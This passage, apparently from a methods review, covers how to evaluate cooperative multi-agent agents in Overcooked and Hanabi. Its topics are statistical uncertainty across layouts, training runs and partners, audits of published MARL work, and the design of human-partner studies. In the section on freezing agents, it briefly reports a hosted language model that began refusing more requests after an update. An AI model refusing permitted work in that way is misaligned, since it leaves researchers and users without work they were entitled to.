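For ordinary self-play agents in the original Overcooked layouts, the self-play/cross-play gaps in that test were 2, 0, 118, 61 and 104 points. Their mean is 57. The standard error estimates how far this mean would typically move if the tester could draw another five kitchens of the same sort. Writing $g_k$ for the gap in kitchen $k$,

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_k (g_k-57)^2}{5-1}}\approx 55,\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{5}}\approx 25$$

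With only five values, a 95 per cent interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side of the mean, so it runs from about −12 to 126. These results are therefore consistent with an average gap of zero and with one worth six soups a game. Even if Gessler and colleagues had measured each gap perfectly, the standard error would still be about 25, because it comes from the differences between kitchens.

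The interval is only an illustration, because the layouts are not a random sample. Carroll and colleagues picked them to pose different problems, and there is no defined population of "similar layouts" for the interval to describe. The calculation also assumes a roughly bell-shaped distribution, but these gaps fall into two clusters.

A tester who used only the first two layouts, Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, would have found an average gap of 1 and seen no problem with self-play. The average gap in the other three is 94. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) uses three of the five layouts (Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring), with 100 games per test. It compares how well teams play after training together and does not study the gap, which averages 40 across those three layouts.

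If other kitchens varied as much as these five, it would take about 32 of them to narrow the interval to 20 points, or one soup, on either side of the mean.

Comparing two methods takes fewer kitchens when both are tested in the same ones, because a hard kitchen tends to be hard for both. When Gessler and colleagues trained agents from a wider range of starting states, the gap rose by 2 points and 1 point in the first two kitchens and fell by 47, 53 and 60 in the other three. The average reduction is 31 points, with a standard error of 14, which would double to 28 if the two sets of gaps were treated as unrelated. Even with the kitchens matched, the 95 per cent interval for the average reduction runs from −6 to 69.

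### Four sources of luck

Suppose two agents play with the same partners in the same layouts, and $\hat D$ is the average difference between their scores. Its variance, the square of its standard error, is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat D)\approx\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{layout}}}{K}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{partner}}}{L}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{E}$$

Here $K$ is the number of layouts, $L$ the number of partners, $R$ the number of training runs per method and $E$ the number of games (episodes) per method. Each $\sigma^2$ measures how much the difference between the agents' scores varies because of one of these factors alone. For example, $\sigma^2_{\text{layout}}$ is large if one agent leads by 50 points in some kitchens and trails by 10 in others.

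Playing more games shrinks only the last term. The table shows this using invented standard deviations of 30 points for layouts, 20 for partners, 20 for runs and 40 for games.

| Layouts | Partners | Runs | Games | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 500 | 17.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 5,000 | 17.3 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 500 | 16.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 500 | 16.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 500 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 500 | 12.4 |

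A small pilot can show which term is largest, and that is where the budget should go.

The formula leaves out the effects of particular combinations, such as a partner who is awkward in only one layout. It also assumes that the same runs and partners appear in every layout. Overcooked researchers often train new agents for each layout, in which case the run term has to be divided by $K\times R$.

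*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives a similar formula for tests where each training run has its own set of environments, and warns against pooling all the games as if they were independent. With five environments per run and 100 games in each, pooling makes the run term 500 times too small. A simple precaution is to average the games first. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, repeats each experiment 25 times and counts each repetition's average as one observation.

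Readers also need to check which terms a published interval includes. Many researchers follow *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), which recommends a stratified bootstrap. A bootstrap recalculates the result thousands of times, each time on a new sample drawn from the existing data. The stratified version redraws the training runs within each task but always keeps the same tasks, so it leaves out the layout term. In the example above, omitting that term would lower the standard error from 17.4 to 11.1.

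That interval is right for a claim about those five kitchens but too narrow for a claim about kitchens in general. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, states the same limit for its own bootstrap, which holds the tasks fixed and captures only the variation between attempts.

*RRSI* (2026), also on language-model agents, resamples the tasks instead. It reports two complete runs of a method for improving an agent's supporting code, and their final scores differed by at most 1.8 points on any of nine sets of tasks. That difference is well inside the intervals from resampling tasks, so the choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of run. But two runs are weak evidence of how much runs vary. Resampling layouts wouldn't work well for an Overcooked test, because five layouts are too few for a bootstrap.

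The relevant count depends on the claim. In the Melting Pot contest, Trivedi and colleagues evaluated each final entry in 80 games on each of 51 scenarios, or 4,080 games. The 51 scenarios are the more useful count for a claim about new co-players in familiar worlds, but a claim about new worlds rests on only four substrates, as the contest calls its worlds.

### Pairs that share an agent

The pairs in a cross-play matrix are not independent because they share agents. Political scientists have the same problem with data on pairs of countries. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) notes that a change of leader in one country can affect its relations with all the others.

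In their simulations, each pair's result includes a contribution from each member and one specific to the pair. Applied to cross-play among $N$ agents, this gives

$$S_{ij}=\mu+a_i+a_j+e_{ij},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\overline{XP})=\frac{4\sigma_a^2}{N}+\frac{2\sigma_e^2}{N(N-1)}$$

where $a_i$ is how much better or worse than average agent $i$ does with everyone, and $e_{ij}$ is how well that particular pair gets on. (This ignores who sits in which seat.) With ten agents and both variances equal to 1, the standard error is 0.65. Treating all 45 pairs as independent gives 0.26, which makes the interval two and a half times too narrow.

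Splitting the agents into five separate pairs, as Forkel and colleagues do, gives a standard error of 0.77. This leaves some possible pairings unused, but it doesn't understate the uncertainty. Aronow and colleagues offer a correction that uses every pair, but they found it reliable only with at least 50 to 100 or so units (here, agents), far more than most cross-play studies train.

Wolski and colleagues also use separate pairs, partly because of the implementation where three of eight agents were weak. They object that when everyone plays everyone, the weak agents enter a disproportionate number of pairings. Weak agents do enter 18 of the 28 pairings, but splitting the eight agents at random into four separate pairs gives the same share on average. Separate pairs therefore correct the interval, but making the average steadier requires more training runs. Wolski and colleagues add that cross-play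 scores tend to cluster around several distinct values, so a handful of runs can miss a whole cluster.

### How many runs?

Published advice ranges from about five training runs to more than a hundred, mostly because researchers have asked different questions.

*CRAX* (2026) reports that, in eight single-agent tasks, the half-width of the 95 per cent interval fell from about 90 per cent of the mean score with two runs to 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five, with little improvement after that. A small sample can also understate the uncertainty. In two tasks the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to have similar scores.

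Agarwal and colleagues trained five methods 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and drew smaller samples from the results. The confidence interval they recommend was accurate with as few as ten runs per game. But it combined scores from all 26 games, 260 in total, whereas ten runs in each of five kitchens give only 50.

In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) reached a stricter conclusion, that researchers need at least 100 runs per algorithm and task before they can trust the usual confidence intervals. They ran eight algorithms on 14 simple tasks, about 334,000 times per combination, to get nearly exact scores, then checked how often intervals from small samples missed those scores. Few teams can do 100 runs per combination. Training 100 Yokai agents, for example, would take up to 900 hours.

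The number also depends on the size of the difference that matters. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ between two methods whose runs have standard deviation $\sigma$, a common rule of thumb is

$$R\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\ \text{ runs per method}$$

In Coordination Ring, the self-play scores of Gessler and colleagues' ordinary agents had a standard deviation of 8 points. With that little variation, three runs of each method would be enough to detect a difference of one soup, but the tester would have to know the standard deviation already, because three runs are too few to estimate it. The agents trained from varied starting states had a standard deviation of 44 points, because some found a much faster routine than others. With that much variation, detecting the same difference takes about 77 runs of each method.

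### The winner's luck

Even when each method's confidence interval is correct, the winner's score tends to overstate its true level. If ten equally good methods take the same noisy test, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above their true level. With a standard error of 12 points, that is 18 points, or nearly one soup. Only luck that differs between methods contributes to this gap, since an easy set of kitchens raises every method's score.

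The remedy is to retest the winner with new training runs, partners and layouts as well as new games, because new games alone correct only for luck in the games played. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) propose a partial version of this in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (multi-agent reinforcement learning). Researchers may keep the best version of an agent saved during training, but must then measure it over 320 games instead of the usual 32.

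Different rules for choosing which scores to report can reverse a comparison. The CURL paper, which introduced a method for Atari games, reported scores based on the best results during training instead of the usual performance at the end. CURL appeared to beat an older method, DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues applied the same rule to DER, it scored far above CURL's published result.

Selecting tasks after seeing the results has a similar effect. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed public data from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, in which a team of agents fights a computer-controlled army. Across all 14 maps, the training method QMIX beat another called VDN. When they kept only six maps, two each of easy, medium and hard, the two methods performed equally well, and VDN seemed to learn faster. They didn't show how common such subsets are, but there are 3,003 ways to choose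 six maps from 14, so a researcher who looks for a favourable subset has a good chance of finding one.

### What audits of published research found

Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 papers on cooperative agents published from 2016 to 2022. A third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Many used only one environment, usually with a few of its maps, and many did not report how often they tested the agents or over how many games. The papers followed no standard for the number of training runs, and most used few. Published scores for QMIX on one SMAC map differed even between papers that used the same version of the game and the same amount of training.

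*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up covering 29 papers from later in 2022, found little improvement. It reports that a fifth of the papers did not state how they had combined their scores, and that SMAC was still by far the most popular environment. Its figure for measures of spread hardly changed, going from 33.8 per cent in the older papers to 31 per cent. The wording suggests that this is the share of papers with such a measure, but Gorsane and colleagues' account of the older papers suggests that it is the share without one.

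*Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues, 2024) looked at five papers on agents that learn from recorded games. All five papers used SMAC, but no map appeared in every one. Four used five training runs, and the fifth did not report the number. Formanek and colleagues then trained simple baselines ten times each on the same data, which matched or beat the best published result on 35 of 47 datasets. Some of the 35 are ties, which are easy to get with so few runs, but a new method that only ties with a simple baseline is not much of an advance.

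In the newest of these audits, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined what the environments test by training agents with and without memory in 37 scenarios, ten times each. Memory reliably raised the score in only 16. It made no reliable difference in any of the five original Overcooked layouts, any of 11 OvercookedV2 layouts, or Hanabi. Adding ten more such layouts to a suite would therefore provide little extra evidence about an agent's use of memory.

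In nine of the 11 OvercookedV2 layouts, what one agent knew helped predict its teammate's next action beyond what the teammate had seen. The same was true in one of the five original layouts. These findings describe agents trained with two common learning methods, not the games themselves. Hanabi players benefit from remembering earlier hints, for example, but these agents had not learned to do so.

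Most of the papers in these audits tested teams that had trained together, so the findings are only indirect evidence about research on unfamiliar partners. That research also has to sample partners, so it has to cover more with the same resources.

### Averages, worst cases and separate layouts

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores from all tasks and runs, much as ZSC-Eval does across partners. It gives a stable result with fewer runs, but in a suite of five kitchens it can hide complete failure in one of them. Suppose agent A scores 0.8 in four kitchens and zero in the fifth, while agent B scores 0.7 in all five, and every training run gives the same scores. Agent A then has the higher interquartile mean, 0.8 against 0.7, because the calculation discards its zeros.

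| | Mean | Interquartile mean | Worst kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Agent B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Agent A's failures all come from one kitchen, which accounts for a fifth of the scores. The interquartile mean drops the lowest quarter of scores, so it discards all of these failures and ranks agent A first. Jordan and colleagues prefer the ordinary mean because anyone who wants an agent to work reliably on every problem needs a measure that includes the low scores.

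The worst-case score deals with this directly, but it is noisy. If five kitchens are equally hard, the lowest of the five measured scores will on average be about 1.2 standard errors below its true level, for the same reason that a winner's score tends to be too high. The worst-case score also tends to fall as the suite grows, so worst cases from suites of different sizes aren't comparable. A tester who finds a very low score should repeat that kitchen with new training runs before drawing conclusions from it.

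For dozens of tasks, Agarwal and colleagues suggest a performance profile, a curve showing what share of runs exceeds each score. Agent A's curve would start at 80 per cent, because a fifth of its runs never score. For five kitchens, a table with one row per kitchen is simpler and leaves out no kitchen. Each row can give the mean, an interval based on training runs, and the lowest score with any partner. Publishing every run's score as well lets others try different summaries, which is how Gorsane and colleagues could recheck the SMAC result.

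### What a small fixed suite is good for

One argument for small suites is cost. A lab that cannot afford 100 runs in 50 kitchens can often afford 20 runs in three, and for some questions the smaller experiment is better. Jordan and colleagues argue that benchmark comparisons can show that an algorithm worked but not why, and that small controlled experiments can show why at almost any budget. In their survey of reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, 91 per cent of those with experiments compared performance, while only about 35 per cent included controlled experiments of this kind.

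Gessler and colleagues' Button Game is a single tiny game, yet it proves that agents can fail with new partners even when no convention is needed. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) built a simple world in which agents choose jobs at different places on a map. If two agents choose the same job, the nearer one gets it and the other loses a turn, so the researchers can count every clash. They found that some methods had almost the same score even though their agents coordinated quite differently. Penalising clashes during training changed how the agents coordinated but hardly changed the score. Scores alone would not have revealed either result, even in a larger suite.

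Fixed suites also make results comparable. Formanek and colleagues' five papers would have been much easier to compare if they had shared even three maps. Gorsane and colleagues want more tests of generalization, but they accept fixed sets for work that advances in small steps, because randomly generated tasks can make progress harder to measure. They ask the designers of each environment to name a required minimum set, which stops researchers from choosing their own maps after seeing the results.

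| Claim | Can a few fixed layouts support it? |
|---|---|
| "This agent does not work in every kitchen" | Yes, one clear and repeatable failure is enough |
| "Method A beats method B in these kitchens" | Yes, with enough runs and partners |
| "This change to the training caused the improvement here" | Yes, if nothing else changed |
| "The new version is no worse than the old one in these kitchens" | Yes, if the interval rules out a drop large enough to matter |
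| "Method A is better at cooperation" | No, that needs new layouts and partners, and preferably other games |
| "This agent can work with people" | No, that needs people |

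## What tests with real people have found

Testing an agent with people is the only direct way to check whether it can cooperate with them. Such tests tend to be small. Six published between 2019 and 2026 had 40 to 114 participants each. In five of the six, the winning agent had trained in the same kitchens, or the same card game, in which people played with it.

### Does an agent need human data?

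For the 2019 Overcooked study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person played in all five standard kitchens, always with the same type of agent. The agents had trained with copies of themselves, in a population of agents, or with a model that imitated recorded human play.

Overall, the agents trained with the human model did significantly better than the self-play agents (p = 0.01) and the population-trained ones (p < 0.01). They scored highest in three kitchens and about as high as the better of the other two types in the rest. In some kitchens, a person and an agent trained with the human model outscored pairs of people.

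These results leave out 41 of at most 300 games. Some were incomplete, and in many the person watched the agent or got in its way instead of trying to make soup. The participants knew that their partner was an AI, and the researchers suspect that they wanted to see what would break it. When the uncooperative games were included, the lead over the self-play agents just missed significance (p = 0.06). Leaving out people who never tried makes sense for comparing training methods. But some users of any real product will also test its limits, and the published scores don't measure how the agents cope with them.

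Carroll and colleagues say in their introduction that their human model had "much poorer predictive power" for real players, but their results section calls its accuracy decent. Both descriptions can be true, because the model predicted people's moves less well than it predicted the human proxy's, but much better than the self-play agents did. It predicted people very poorly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, which the researchers think is why the agents trained with it did less well there.

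They also considered whether the human model needed to resemble people. A clone plays erratically, so an agent that trains with it sees more situations, and this alone could make the agent more robust. They thought this explanation unlikely in 2019, but it is harder to dismiss now that Gessler and colleagues have found that unfamiliar states cause most of the failures in these kitchens.

The 2021 test of fictitious co-play also suggests that variety can substitute for human data. Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Each person played with agents from every training method, with the agents and kitchens in random order. After every two games, participants reported which of the two partners they preferred and how strongly. The fictitious co-play agents scored higher than agents trained with a human model, and participants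 preferred them.

However, the human model in this comparison was built from very little data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and used half of the data to build the training partner. Carroll and colleagues had 12 to 17 games of about the same length per kitchen, and also used half. The 2021 result shows that fictitious co-play beats training with a model built from a few games, but a model built from hundreds of games might have done better.

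Simulated tests suggest why the new agents did well. When Strouse and colleagues left the untrained and half-trained partners out of training, the agents' average fell from 8.6 to 1.0 deliveries per game with an untrained partner, and from 10.6 to 4.7 with a human proxy. Many participants in an online study are beginners, so practice with weak partners probably helped the agents work with them too.

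### Hanabi partners for beginners and experts

Most of these studies judge how good a partner an agent is only by comparing it with other agents. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared two Hanabi agents with expert human players.

The researchers recruited 56 testers through Reddit, Discord, social media advertisements and the forum of BoardGameArena, an online board game site. The experts came from a Discord group and had each played for more than 500 hours. Every tester played one game with an expert and one with each agent, in random order and without knowing which was which. The researchers disabled chat, gave everyone a random username and made the agents pause before moving, so that testers could not identify them by their speed.

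Both agents learned from about 240,000 human games. The simpler one was a best response to a human clone. The other, called piKL3, trained with improved clones of several skill levels, under a penalty that kept it close to human play, and also searched ahead during the game. These are the average scores out of 25, with zero for any team that lost all its lives:

| Testers | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With piKL3 |
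|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 2 newcomers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Both agents outscored the human experts overall, but the human experts outscored both agents when the tester was also an expert. Researchers who recruited testers only from an expert forum would have concluded that people make much better partners than either agent.

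piKL3's overall lead of 2.6 points is also uncertain. Each average for the whole group has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.5 points. If the scores were independent, the lead would be only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, so it could be chance. Comparing each tester's scores across partners might be more precise, since the same people played with all three.

The agents also had an advantage because they had learned from BoardGameArena games, and the researchers recruited some of the testers on that site's forum. The experts tend to play elsewhere and are used to partners who share their conventions. The study is good evidence that experts struggle with strangers of mixed ability, which few people had measured before, but weaker evidence that the agents would be better partners than experts for a group of players whose games the agents had never seen.

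In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues had experts alternate between the two agents for up to 20 games, this time knowing which agent they were playing with. Teams averaged 22.23 with piKL3 and 21.21 with the simpler agent, and reached a perfect score in 32 and 23 per cent of games, respectively. The reported p-values were 0.097 for the scores and 0.058 for the perfect games. Judging by the reported standard errors, the tests were one-sided and treated all 224 games as independent. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.11, so piKL3's advantage over the simpler agent remains unproven with experts, as it does with the general group.

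### Three studies from 2026

In May 2026, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reported the most intensive of the recent Overcooked tests. Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven training methods in each of the five standard kitchens. The researchers hid the methods' names and balanced the order of play. Their state-blocking agents scored highest in all five kitchens. They also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for smooth teamwork.

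*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used a related game, Burrito-PO, in which the cooks make burritos and can see only the part of the kitchen near them. When its partner is out of view, the agent has to guess where they are and what they are doing. After a tutorial and a minute of free practice, 66 volunteers played one two-minute game with each of three agents in random order. The researchers' agent averaged 476 points, compared with 370 and 356 for the other two, and 48 of the 66 volunteers ranked it first.

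In November, Zhang and colleagues published a test of an agent trained with varied partners across varied kitchens. They recruited 73 people through Prolific and assigned each to either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Everyone played one 200-step game with each of six methods. For each game, the researchers drew one of eight separately trained agents, so that one lucky or unlucky training run wouldn't decide a method's score. Their method scored significantly higher than the other five, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

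| Study | Participants | Setting | Games each | Partners compared | Measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, 2019 | 60, Mechanical Turk | Overcooked, 5 kitchens | 5 | 1 of 3 agent types per person | Score | Agents trained with a human model did best |
| Strouse and colleagues, 2021 | 114, Prolific | Overcooked, 5 kitchens | Several with each method | Fictitious co-play and its rivals | Score, preference | Fictitious co-play did best |
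| Hu and colleagues, 2022 | 56, forums and advertisements | Hanabi, 2 players | 3 | 2 agents and human experts | Score | Agents led overall, experts led with expert testers |
| *State Blocking*, May 2026 | 40, paid | Overcooked, 5 kitchens | 35 | 7 methods | Score, collisions, rating | State blocking did best |
| Yang and colleagues, October 2026 | 66, volunteers | Burrito-PO | 3 | 3 agents | Score, ranking, ratings | Their agent did best |
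| Zhang and colleagues, November 2026 | 73, Prolific | Overcooked, 1 of 2 kitchens per person | 6 | 6 methods | Score, ratings | Their method did best |

In all six studies, the developers of the leading agent ran the test and trained the agents it competed with. This matters because a method's results can depend on who trains it. In the state-blocking study's cross-play tests, fictitious co-play averaged 160 points over four kitchens and cross-environment cooperation averaged 132. Jha and colleagues, who invented cross-environment cooperation, had found that it scored higher than fictitious co-play over the five standard kitchens.

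The choice of methods to compare also matters. In Jha and colleagues' own test with people, E3T scored higher than cross-environment cooperation in the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit kitchens. A year and a half later, Zhang and colleagues used the same two kitchens and included cross-environment cooperation, but not E3T or state blocking. Their method beat five others, but that doesn't establish that it is the best available partner for people in those kitchens.

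The three 2026 studies also had people play only with agents, so their results can rank the agents but can't show whether any agent is as good a partner as another person.

### Familiar kitchens and participants

All the Overcooked studies in the table use kitchens from the 2019 set, and the newest uses only two of them. The state-blocking agents trained separately in each of the five test kitchens, with settings the researchers tuned for each one. Yang and colleagues also trained a separate agent for each of their four kitchens. They don't say which kitchen people played in during the human test, so it is hard to compare the human scores with the simulated ones.

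Zhang and colleagues kept both test kitchens out of training for their own method and for cross-environment cooperation. The other four methods had trained in those kitchens, which put the winning method at a disadvantage. But the developers already knew the two kitchens from simulated tests, and their generator builds its training kitchens from the same walls as these two.

There is very little evidence from people playing with an agent in a floor plan that is truly unfamiliar to it. The test by You et al., with 20 students, comes closest, because the walls in its training kitchens were not copied from the five test layouts. The larger studies provide little evidence about whether an agent can work with people in any kitchen, however low their p-values are.

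The people in the final tests overlap with those used in development less than the kitchens do, but the two groups are not always fully separate. Carroll and colleagues recruited people on Mechanical Turk both for the games that trained their human model and for the final test, and had them play the kitchens in the same order both times. In the Hanabi study, the testers recruited on BoardGameArena's forum may have included people whose games were in the training data. Drawing on the same source doesn't make the results wrong, but it limits them to similar people.

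By contrast, Zhang and colleagues recruited participants only for the final test. Their simulated tests, and those in the state-blocking study, used models trained to imitate the human players Carroll and colleagues recorded in 2019. Those few dozen players have therefore influenced what researchers count as human-like play in Overcooked ever since.

### Where people and simulations disagree

The method that does best in simulation usually does best with people too. In the state-blocking study, the same method came first in every kitchen with both human proxies and real players. Zhang and colleagues' method led in cross-play, with human proxies, and with people. Yang and colleagues' agent led with artificial partners in all four kitchens and also led with people.

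When the same method wins in simulation and with people, that is encouraging for anyone who can run only simulated tests, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Researchers usually organise a human study after their agent has done well in simulation, so agents that do badly there but would suit people never reach the human test. A shared winner is also little evidence of how the other methods would rank. ZSC-Eval compared human rankings with those from three sets of artificial partners and found that the order can change a good deal.

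Differences between agents can also shrink in tests with real people. Carroll and colleagues found that training with a human model helped less with them than with the human proxy used in simulation. But after the human study, the researchers improved their training settings and reran only the simulations, so some of the difference in effect may come from the new settings.

Absolute scores can fall even when the ranking stays the same. In the 2022 Hanabi study, the simpler agent averaged 23.19 with the clone it had trained with but 16.73 with human testers, so the first score overestimated its performance with people by more than six points. Hu and colleagues suspected overfitting even from the first score, because it was so high for a partner as weak as the clone.

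Jha and colleagues' study found a clearer reversal, in which cross-environment cooperation beat E3T in cross-play but lost to it when paired with people. Two agents that both give way easily can still work well together, which may be why cross-play did not predict the result with people.

Giving artificial partners human limits can make simulations more realistic. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, do this in a game where two players land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The simulated partners take around 140 to 190 milliseconds to respond to what they see, need a short recovery after each action, and miss small changes in speed and angle. Carroll and colleagues had seen a related problem in Overcooked, where agents that planned for perfect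 movement did badly with a slower human proxy.

Simmons and colleagues have also designed a test with people to see whether it ranks the training methods in the same order as cross-play does. In October 2026 they described it as forthcoming. Their results for the teaming agents so far come from artificial partners and don't yet show that practice with slower, less perceptive partners helps an agent work with people.

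### How people make up for an agent's faults

A human proxy usually plays the same way however badly the game is going, but people learn. Carroll and colleagues report that in Cramped Room, their self-play agents always took the same route to the serving hatch after picking up a soup, even if a person stood in the way. A proxy might keep blocking the route for the whole game, while a person soon learns to step aside. The team's score then recovers even though the agent is no more flexible.

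The researchers think the differences between agents were smaller with people partly because people worked around the agents' awkward habits. Self-play agents have the most such habits, so they gain the most from this. The researchers' explanation is a guess based on watching games, and they don't present it as a measured effect.

The Hanabi results also suggest that people adapt to the agent they play with. In single games with expert testers, piKL3 scored 2.4 points more than the simpler agent. In repeated games with experts, its lead was 1.0, because average scores rose by 4.3 points with the simpler agent and by 2.9 with piKL3. The experts may have learned to read both agents and had more to learn about the simpler one. The comparison doesn't prove this, because only 14 experts played the single games, and those in the repeated games knew which agent they had and earned money for each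 point.

Averaging over several games can hide a poor first meeting. If an agent's habits reduced the team's output by three soups in the first game, two in the second, one in the third and none in the fourth and fifth, the average loss would be 1.2 soups per game, less than half the loss in the first game. For a claim about zero-shot coordination, only the first game matters. If the agent will work with the same person every day, the later games are more informative, as is the amount of effort the person had to make.

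The 2026 studies gave participants very different amounts of practice. Participants in the state-blocking study played with each method five times, once per kitchen, and had 35 games in which to improve. Balancing the order stops this practice from favouring one method, but the average still describes fairly experienced players. Zhang and colleagues' participants played with each method only once, for half the length of a standard game, so they had much less time to work around its faults.

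Some measures show who is adapting. Zhang and colleagues asked participants whether the agent adapted to them and whether it often got in their way. The state-blocking researchers counted collisions, which can show poor coordination that the score misses. But they divided collisions by deliveries, so the measure partly reflects the score. If two teams each have ten collisions, a team with five deliveries gets a 2 and a team with ten deliveries gets a 1.

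A good agent also adapts to its partner. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from their agent's internal activity whether its partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training. When they applied it to games with people, the participants it placed in the late stage reported the most experience with Overcooked on average. The match was loose, and it doesn't prove that the agent used this information to help people. In simulation, the agent did change its behaviour with its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was well trained, but finished filling a nearly full pot itself if the partner was a beginner.

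### Preference and score

People may not want to play with an agent again even if the team scores well. In the best-known example, Siu and colleagues (2021) had people play Hanabi with a rule-based program called SmartBot and with an agent trained by Other-Play. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot and rated it higher on nearly every question about trust and teamwork.

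In Jha and colleagues' Overcooked test, people preferred the cross-environment agents to E3T, although E3T scored higher. That preference could matter more than the score if an agent has to work with volunteers or paying customers, because they can stop using a partner they dislike. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that when an agent trained with an imperfect human model makes odd moves, people may decide their partner makes no sense and quit.

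In the 2026 studies, people preferred the agent that scored highest. Yang and colleagues' agent led on all six of their rating scales, with 5.27 out of 7 for overall teamwork compared with 3.45 and 3.18 for its two rivals. Of those rivals, the one with the slightly higher average score (370 against 356) received lower ratings on every scale. The difference in score is small enough to be chance, so the ratings may be better evidence of which rival people would rather work with.

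Participants' ratings of their partners were not fully independent of the score, because Yang and colleagues displayed it during play. Participants may have preferred the winning agent partly because their team scored well with it. SmartBot's advantage is harder to explain this way, since its teams scored about the same as those with the Other-Play agent.

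## Running a credible test with people the agent has never met

The two main weaknesses of past human studies were that the agents mostly knew the kitchens and that the agents' developers ran the test. A tester can avoid both. Published guidance rarely covers partners in games. The closest guidance is for randomized controlled trials, which randomly assign people to work with or without AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) draws 33 guidelines from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. Most of them apply equally well to comparing two agents, though nobody has yet checked whether following them improves a study.

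### State the claim before recruiting anyone

The claim that an agent "works well in a team with people" is too vague to test. According to *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on human-AI teams, "team" can mean one person taking advice from an AI, a peer group using a chatbot, or a whole clinical workflow.

*Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for reporting a result. A tester can fill in everything but the numbers ahead of time, and if the developers can't agree on the wording, they aren't ready to recruit participants. For Overcooked, the report might read, "Among adults who had never played, in two-cook kitchens of this kind, agent A earned __ more points than agent B in a first game."

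The people should match the intended users, and the tester should record their relevant characteristics before the first game. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) tested Hanabi agents with 241 people recruited through a university subject pool and mailing lists. To protect privacy, the researchers did not ask about age or cultural background, so they can't tell whether the results differ by either.

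### Keep people, their data and the layouts out of development

Nobody whose games helped train or tune the agent should take part in the final test. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) reports a study that kept these groups separate. The researchers studied 96 people playing with one another, then recruited 24 others to play with the AI. They balanced both samples by sex and age to make them comparable.

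On a recruitment website, the tester can block the account numbers of everyone who took part in earlier studies, but participants can still tell each other about the task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests on chemical and biological risks, warns that this is more likely when they know each other or share a location. In a slow game such as Hanabi, they could also ask a chatbot for moves. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers with experience of trials on how AI changes human performance. One remedy they collected is an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty and the researchers can exclude their data.

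The test layouts need to be held out too. If anyone on the development team knows the agent's score in a test kitchen before the test begins, that kitchen is no longer held out.

### Freeze the agent and register the analysis

Freezing covers the agent's weights, code and prompt, and the screen participants see. A language model on a company's server is harder to freeze. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, although its name had not changed. The best solution is a guarantee from the provider that the version will stay fixed. Failing that, the tester can spread all the agents evenly over the days of the study and give the model the same few game positions each morning. A clear change in its answers is a reason to pause the study.

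The tester then files a dated plan in a public registry, as entrants to the Hanabi proxy challenge must do before their run. The plan names one main outcome, the number of participants, the statistical test, and the rules for excluding games and for stopping early. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends reporting results with and without the excluded participants, because excluding people who play to break the agent can change whether a result is significant, as it did in the 2019 Overcooked study.

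Zhang and colleagues had each person play with every method but compared the scores with a test meant for unrelated groups. A paired test would probably have been more sensitive, because it compares each person's scores across methods and so removes differences in skill between people. They did use a paired test for the ratings.

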